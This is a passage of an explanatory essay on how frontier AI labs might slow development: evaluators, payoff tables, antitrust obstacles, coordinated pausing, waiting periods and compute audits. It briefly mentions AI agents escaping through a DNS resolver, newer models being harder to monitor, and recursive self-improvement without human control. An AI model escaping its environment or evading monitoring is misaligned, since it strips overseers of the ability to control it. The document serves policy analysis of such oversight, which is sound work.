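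The best reply to Karpf is that publication can hurt a company even if nobody can fine it. Customers, employees, investors and legislators read the findings, and Anthropic has a lot to lose because it relies on its reputation for care to recruit staff and win customers. Publication also exposes the evaluators to criticism. Cotra argues that if they explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it much harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

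This reply is weaker after the November redactions, because outsiders can't judge a conclusion well if they can't see most of the best evidence for it. Bad publicity also works best on companies that care about looking safe, which are probably not the ones most likely to cheat.

The other part of the reply is that law can come later. Amodei included embedded evaluators among five elements of the legislation he proposed in November, and Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. Starting voluntarily lets people find out what evaluators need before lawmakers write it into law. But a voluntary scheme can also make a law seem less urgent, and the company controls the terms until one passes. Karpf seems right that the present arrangement can't stop a company determined to break its word, though it can make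 it harder for the company to do so unnoticed.

### If a company broke its promise

Suppose a company has promised not to begin pretraining its next model before 1 January. In early December, an embedded evaluator checks the company's computing schedule and finds a job that has occupied most of a data centre for a week.

Under a voluntary scheme, the outside evaluator first asks the staff responsible for the run. They say it is only a test, which is plausible because labs run many smaller experiments before a large training run. She looks at the size of the model, the amount of data and whether the team plans to keep the result, and concludes that the real run has begun.

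The evaluator can't order anyone to stop the job, so training continues while she writes a report and the company reviews her draft. Her strongest evidence is the job's size and starting date. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, so a company with similar terms could remove both facts. She can still publish her conclusion and tell readers that the company redacted the evidence. The company replies that she misunderstood a test and continues training, and readers can't tell who is right.

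The company may still suffer, since employees might resign and customers might leave. Karpf mentions the argument of Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much more aggressive towards the industry. The agency might treat a broken public promise as deception. Rivals could do the most damage, by deciding that their own promises no longer bind them. The company would then lose its head start, but the slowdown would also end. If the company cancels the evaluator's access, nobody will be there to notice the next breach.

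Now suppose a law makes the starting date binding, defines pretraining by the amount of computing power used, and requires evaluators to report suspected breaches to a regulator within three days. It also forbids the company to remove them for reporting. The evaluator makes the same discovery, but this time she reports it to the regulator, who demands the complete records, including any commercial secrets left out of the public report. The regulator orders the company to suspend the run while it investigates, and the company can challenge the order in court. If the regulator finds a breach, it fines the company. The fine has to exceed what the head start was worth, or the company may treat it as a cost of business.

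The law would still depend on the evaluator finding the job. A company that wanted to hide it could rent computers elsewhere or split it into pieces that each looked like a test, and six people might easily miss either.

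## Why rivals find it hard to slow down together

Two companies can both want a slower race and still keep racing, because each has to worry about what the other will do. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose companies A and B each choose between pacing and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits, its safety and anything else it cares about.

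| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

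A penalty can solve this problem. Suppose a company that races has probability q of being caught, and loses F if it is. Racing while B paces now yields 4 − qF on average, and pacing still yields 3, so pacing is better once qF exceeds 1. If F is 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 25%. If F is 2, it has to exceed 50%, and if F is less than 1, even certain detection isn't enough. Embedded evaluators are Amodei's way of raising q, but they do little to change F.

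False accusations make this harder. If evaluators wrongly accuse a pacing company 10% of the time, pacing also loses some of its value. With a penalty F of 4, the chance of catching a real cheat then has to exceed 35%. A bigger prize also makes it harder. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, a penalty of 4 would never be enough, however good the evaluators were. This is a real concern with recursive self-improvement, because a small head start might grow into a large one.

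The source of the penalty for racing also matters. A legal fine applies whether or not the rival has kept its word. If the only penalty is that the rival will start racing too, that penalty disappears once the rival is already racing, so two racing companies have no reason to stop.

### When a disaster would hurt the winner too

The first example assumes that a company gains by racing alone. Amodei's warnings suggest it might not, since a swarm that took over the internet would also hurt the company that built it. Suppose this risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

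Now if B paces, A prefers to pace too, because 3 is more than 2.5. Joint pacing is therefore stable without any penalty. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because 2 is more than 1, so joint racing is stable too. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should pace only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pace. Evaluators would still be useful, but mainly to reassure companies that want to cooperate.

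If racing were even more likely to cause a disaster, so that two companies racing each other each got only 0.5, A would do better to pace even while B raced, since pacing would get it 1. Häggström has roughly this situation in mind when he says a company should stop whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic's public statements imply that the companies are in the case where joint pacing and joint racing are both stable. In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even after verifying that its rivals had paused. The July statement by lab employees fits either case, because it describes only pressure on companies not to slow down unilaterally, and pacing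 alone is a company's worst outcome in both.

Anthropic may well mean what it says, but a company that planned to cheat would say the same thing. Even a sincere lab might keep going. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue. Coxon accused Anthropic's staff of believing this. A lab with that belief would rate racing alone as much safer than 2.5 suggests, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

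One unworried company can also lead the others to race. If A thinks racing alone is worth 2.5 and B thinks it is worth 4, B races whatever A does, and A races in response. A penalty would then need to change only B's behaviour. Meta, which rejects a coordinated slowdown, might be in B's position.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has objected that a lone pause would only change who leads. It also warned in June that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" and leave everyone less safe. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a lab stopped improving its models for four months, its rivals' models would be able to complete tasks about twice as long as its own models could.

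The argument is much weaker against a short delay. In the two-company example, each company chooses once between pacing and racing, but real companies can slow down a little, see how their rivals respond and then choose again. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining risked far less than an open-ended halt would have. If a rival also slowed down, a longer delay could be safer, and if none did, Anthropic could return to its old pace. This gradual approach works only while no single step gives a rival a lead that others can't close, so it is easier to try early.

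Such steps would probably take a long time to add up to a large slowdown. To agree on a large one directly, companies would have to discuss when they will and won't build their products, which is legally very risky in the United States.

### Why the law distrusts an agreement to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output.

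An agreement among AI labs to delay new models gives customers less than competition would have, just as an agreement among a town's bakers to bake less bread leaves customers with less bread at a higher price. A court that saw the delay this way would not consider whether it made anyone safer.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so companies can't easily defend an agreement by arguing that competition in their industry is too dangerous.

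Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI labs, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But he also notes that the commitments, verification and consequences for cheating that make a joint pause work are evidence that the companies have made an agreement. In the two-company example, whatever raises q and F also makes the case against the companies easier to prove.

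A company that slows down on its own faces little antitrust risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. But Anthropic considers this the least useful kind of slowdown.

### The lawsuit against the labs

Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the labs asking Congress for an exemption, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

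The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver to argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that the labs would need a waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

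The evidence varies a lot between companies. Musk and Hassabis only expressed support, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators doesn't delay a product. Amodei's plan is vague, which may help the defendants, because an agreement to slow down is hard to prove when nobody has named a rate or date. The labs' several weeks of joint work could matter more. They have a much better defence if they spent that time on common safety tests than if they discussed when to release their models.

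Whatever its outcome, this case shows why permission from a federal agency might not be enough. An agency can promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs can still seek three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. A lab's lawyers might advise against an agreement even if they expected to defend it successfully in court, because winning could take years.

### What a narrow waiver would permit

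Amodei wanted the US government to mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government could stay out of the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Read literally, this would protect the conversations but not necessarily the agreements that came out of them. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped through a DNS resolver. A waiver for safety conversations would clearly cover that, and existing law might allow it anyway. If the two companies then agree not to start a larger training run before March, they have limited output and would need a much broader exemption. Amodei's second step, which includes common limits on the rate of progress, requires agreements like this one.

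Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed experts. The most common answer was that the labs needed no exemption but guidance from the agencies would help. Several experts distrusted Congress to write a sensible exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition, and preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it when technology changes. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say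 how many people it asked, so this is a range of expert opinion, not a poll.

Others doubt that the labs need an antitrust exemption to start work. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, by Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

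Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption fits Miller's view. The two are probably right about sharing information on security flaws and developing common tests. But a joint limit on how fast the labs improve their models, the only one of these measures that would slow them down, is much riskier.

### The answer from Washington

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The FTC shares enforcement of federal antitrust law with the Justice Department. In April, the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI,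 but without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). He said this five months before Amodei's request, so it indicates his attitude but is not a response to Amodei.

Congress could protect the labs from private lawsuits as well, which the agencies can't do. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

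Guidance might be easier to get. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), and later extended the deadline for comments to 21 May. Several commenters asked for protection for safety work between AI labs. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The Chamber's experts also recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. To request a letter, the labs would have to write down what they want to do, which would be useful in itself.

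### Europe would need its own answer

An American waiver wouldn't protect the labs in the European Union, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts some that do more good than harm. Companies could once ask the European Commission to exempt an individual agreement, but the EU abolished that system in 2004, as Constantin notes. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and the Commission can fine them if they get it wrong.

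An agreement has to meet four conditions, and pacing would have some trouble with each:

- **It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.** The labs would have to argue that safer progress counts, even if it is slower.
- **Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit.** Customers would wait longer for better models, in return for a lower risk of disaster.
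- **The restrictions must be indispensable.** A regulator could ask why each lab couldn't adopt the same safeguards alone.
- **The agreement must not eliminate competition.** A pact works best if every frontier lab joins, but that also leaves the fewest competitors outside it. The labs could reply that they would still compete on price and service.

The Commission has created a limited safe harbour for sustainability standards, under which competitors can, for example, agree to stop using a polluting material. The conditions include letting any competitor take part and not exchanging more sensitive information than necessary. The safe harbour appears in guidelines, which don't bind the courts. It could be a model for common AI safety standards, but it is a poor model for limiting the speed of AI development, because competitors who follow a sustainability standard can still improve their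 products as fast as they like.

Constantin concludes that Europe cannot grant a waiver. The Commission can still give the labs informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance would not bind national courts.

### A pause that a failed test would trigger

Researchers had worked on these problems well before Amodei's essay. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous test result at one lab should lead all of them to pause. Their scheme has five steps:

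1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with any similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

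During a pause, developers would also stop deploying similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. They couldn't restrict access to an open-weight model, so Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't release the weights of frontier models.

A lab that finds a danger in its own model and pauses alone would normally fall behind, so it has a reason not to look very hard for dangers. The scheme greatly weakens that reason by making the lab's rivals stop as well. A lab could still skip the tests to avoid a pause, and Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes and outside investigators to catch this.

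The attack on Hugging Face shows where the scheme would be difficult to apply. Under the scheme, when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, someone would have had to decide whether Anthropic's models were similar enough that Anthropic should pause too. Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar" or say how dangerous a model must be to fail. When they wrote, outside testers had examined leading models and found no dangerous capabilities of this kind, so neither definition was urgent, but both would now determine which companies lose money.

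Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead compares their antitrust risks.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Formal agreement | A promise to its competitors | High; a court might find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each company's own contract with the auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
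| Legal requirement | A statute | Low, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

Of these options, the legal requirement best addresses both cheating and antitrust risk. A statute can set a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and it removes most of the antitrust risk because the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Without one, a shared auditor is probably the best design available, since contracts can give the auditor access and the right to warn other labs. A cautious company would still need guidance from the agencies before signing up.

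### From the October proposals to December

In October, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter's subtitle, "How Smart Is Too Smart?", points to one obstacle, choosing how capable a model may become before its developer must hold back. The Information expected OpenAI to find it hard to pace AI at all, and harder still to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

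Anthropic said in its June essay that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also needs several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped, which means Chinese labs would have to take part. Amodei's September plan leaves most of this for later negotiations.

By early December, the labs had made compatible promises about outside evaluators, but they had not announced a joint limit on how fast they would improve their models or a penalty for exceeding one. Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run without needing a waiver or a rival's consent.

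## Waiting periods before AI is used to improve AI

Amodei's September essay did not say how much companies should slow down. On 30 November, he announced several steps in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

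### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlines legislation with five elements. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment:** Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
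3. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit:** A company would have to wait for a set time before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier:** The law would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond them "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes it.

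The speed limit would hold back even a model that had passed every test, unlike the thresholds, which would hold back a model only if its safeguards had fallen behind its abilities.

### Why 60 to 90 days, and why only 14 at Anthropic

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that companies have used AI to do for years, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which models would build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so.

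A law therefore has to draw a line somewhere in between, and listing permitted tasks would be a very hard way to do it. A waiting period draws the line by time instead, so companies could keep using AI in research, but not their newest AI. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days initially and would let a qualified agency increase this substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

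The idea predates Amodei's essay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposed, among other measures, a much stricter version under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

Anthropic's own wait is an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it. He says it is starting with 14 days because even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to work on the next generation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of commercial pressure, since investors want new models and rivals keep producing them.

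That is probably right. Amodei writes in the essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 days with every new model while its rivals didn't wait could soon use up most of a lead that size. A law would make its rivals wait too.

### How a wait slows the loop

If a lab needs T days to get from one generation of models to the next, a rule that adds w days before each new model may start work on its successor lengthens that time to T + w days. Progress then falls to T/(T + w) of its former rate.

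| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that the lab makes no progress during the wait, which means older models can't do the new model's work.

The same wait slows a fast lab more than a slow one. It also caps the number of generations a year, however fast research becomes. A 14-day wait allows at most about 26, and a 60-day wait allows about six.

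The ceiling matters most if AI shortens each generation, as Amodei fears. Suppose the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the last. Without a wait, the first six generations take about 177 days and the next six take less than three. Nobody could check six generations of models in three days. With a 14-day wait per generation, the first six take about 261 days and the next six about 87. So a wait that makes little difference at today's pace could greatly slow development later.

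### Older models keep working

A lab would keep using its previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the extra progress from using the new one.

At present, a 14-day waiting period can't slow progress very much. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help, according to The Straits Times. At that rate, researchers who gave up AI altogether for 14 days would lose about a week of progress, and those who only went back to the previous model would lose less.

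AI's contribution may be smaller still. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra power explains much of the speedup. In one formula he uses, doubling research labour speeds up progress by only about 46% if computing power stays the same. A waiting period reduces the labour that AI supplies but does not reduce computing power.

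*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the overall effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait because several generations of AI each have to wait. But they are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, because research continues during each wait with an AI that is only slightly behind the new one.

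The AI Futures Project's own figures are similar. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He calls his assumptions generous because he assumes the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

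Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his figures are the middle values of very wide ranges. Still, the reason the delays are short doesn't depend on the details of the modelling. As long as the previous AI model is nearly as good as the new one, its users lose little by waiting.

A wait would still have some effect. Developers could use the previous model to build several improved models while the newest one waits, but none of those could help improve others until its own wait was over. Under a 14-day rule, a chain in which each model helps build the next could therefore grow by at most about 26 models a year. Each step might be a large improvement, but there would be at least 14 days between steps.

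A limit on computing power would take effect sooner than a waiting period. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move computing power from research on capabilities to other uses, such as serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive self-improvement by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Ignoring politics, elifland and romeo would have both, the cap for its immediate effect and the waiting period for its long-term benefits.

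### Is 14 days worth having?

Häggström bases his complaint that Anthropic was barely touching the brakes on a simple calculation. He supposes that, once full self-improvement begins, it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days, or less than three months. He thinks six generations may well be a gross overestimate. He also assumes no progress during the waits, so if Gould and Bostock are right that older models would keep the research going, the waits would gain less than 84 days.

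How useful 84 days would be depends on what people need the time for. In the example where each generation takes half as long as the last, the extra 84 days would lengthen the first six generations by almost half, which would be very useful to evaluators trying to test each model. The extra time would be almost no use if alignment needs many years of further research, as Lifland believes.

Häggström also objects to the comparison with full speed. He points out that Anthropic could abandon the project, and argues that it therefore doesn't deserve much credit for doing slightly better than the worst option. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness") and notes that Mowshowitz has defended it too.

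Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy behind the pledge, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, employees and customers reward it, and other companies copy it. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is leading its rivals into two races at once, towards superintelligence and towards better safety practices. Given his low opinion of Anthropic's own standards, he thinks this is a bad trade-off. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

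The waiting period is a good test of this dispute. If the strategy works perfectly, every frontier lab will copy Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company willing to fall into second place could have set an example of 60 days. Mowshowitz supports other parts of the essay, including Amodei's views that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed and that AI companies should stay liable for the harm they cause.

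Amodei had called the pledge "a first small step" from the start, so he and his critics agree that it is small. Lifland views it more favourably than Häggström does, describing the likely delay as "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique. A trial could show, for example, how often staff ask for exceptions and whether evaluators can tell when someone breaks the rule. This is a decent defence of 14 days as a starting point, but it weakens the longer Anthropic keeps the wait at that length.

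### Which models have to wait

Anthropic's pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". That phrase could refer to the company's own best model or to the best in the industry. If it means the industry's best, a lab in second place could catch up with the leader without having to wait.

Amodei's proposal for the law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could also avoid it by giving its own researchers a long series of small upgrades, none significant by itself.

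*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on 11 November, proposes a rule that would prevent this. A company would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until they triggered a new wait. The rule would exempt models below a certain level of ability, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

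The starting date is also a problem. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model, and researchers could use it before the waiting period begins. Annawang would require the company to send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code computed from the exact weights. Only safety testing would be allowed during the wait, which would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as an attack by another AI that only the new model could counter.

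Training would continue during this wait. Annawang rejects a rule that blocks it, partly because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

In the formula above, w should include only the days that the waiting period adds to what the company would have done anyway. If Anthropic would normally test a model for ten days before its researchers used it, a 14-day wait adds only four.

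### Which research has to wait

Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day, according to Parekh. This is one of the better features of the pledge, because for two weeks staff can use the company's strongest model for safety work but must use an older one for capabilities research.

But safety research and capabilities research overlap. Amodei counts fixing faulty training environments as safety work, and a model trained in better environments will often be more capable too. The pledge rules out research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so a team with a good safety reason for its project could apparently proceed even if the project also made the next model stronger.

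In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) classify work by its effect and include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They concede that they can't define the category precisely, but they think the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as a company can't make large capability gains through work it has classified as something else.

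Their definition is harder to evade, but it would also rule out using the newest model for some useful safety research. That drawback seems minor for a 14-day wait but would be significant for a 90-day one, and a regulator might then reasonably prefer to let evaluators approve particular projects.

### Who would notice a breach

A company could break the rule by letting some researchers use the new model a few days early, without releasing anything or starting a large training run. The embedded evaluators might notice, but they would need to know what all of the company's computers were doing.

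Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research, including a delay to internal use, by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody is monitoring. He therefore wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing power, and independent auditors to verify the reports.

Dean and Larsen describe how this could work. The company records every job on its computers, including who started it, when it ran and, where relevant, which model it used. It sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe stronger auditing could keep the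 error to about 6%.

During a waiting period, a frontier lab could do a great deal of forbidden research with 6% of its computing power, although the staff involved would also have to keep quiet. A report that appears every two weeks might also reveal a breach only after a 14-day wait was over. Evaluators would be more likely to catch a breach in time if they could see the company's records as it creates them.

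### Thresholds and the delayed training run

Under the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, a model that reached a threshold would have to wait until its safeguards were good enough, which might take a day or several years.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a voluntary waiting period of this kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks mainly to work on alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and he says no incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

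The company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Parekh also reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more, including several senior leaders, are following. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

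Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", while Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and six weeks is a lot when that lead is a few months. Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

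Lifland thinks his model somewhat underestimates the delay. Transferring staff may slow Anthropic more than the late start does, because it takes people away from research that would otherwise have continued.

For now, Anthropic sets the standard for its own next model and decides whether the model meets it. Amodei's proposed law would let the government overrule the company through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, which is one reason he prefers limits on computing power. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own products.

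## Limits on capability and how to measure it

Enforcing a law that forbids companies to pass a capability threshold requires a way to measure how capable a model is, and so does checking whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. Release dates aren't enough to judge a company's pace, because a company that released half as many models a year but made each one twice as big an improvement would be progressing as fast as before.

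The main candidates for measuring capability are the computing power used in training, test scores, a statistic called perplexity, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In late November OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure, and in December Anthropic explained why it considers perplexity inadequate on its own.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve people's freedom and control over their future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the argument that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

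The post sets out two principles. The ceiling could rise over time as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before a lab passes each capability threshold, it should have to show that its safeguards are good enough for the next stage.

OpenAI's two existing thresholds, High and Critical, concern particular dangers, such as hacking, and bind only OpenAI. The new ones would cover general ability and apply to every frontier lab.

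Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, because a lab that can't see what its agents are doing can't easily tell whether its other safeguards work. It is also urgent, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor.

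The post sets no timetable and doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the idea a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair description of what OpenAI has committed to so far. If each lab decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, the ceiling will hold back only the labs that judge themselves strictly. It could become a real limit if someone else decided, but they would still need a way to measure capability.

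### Training compute

Existing laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to set thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶.

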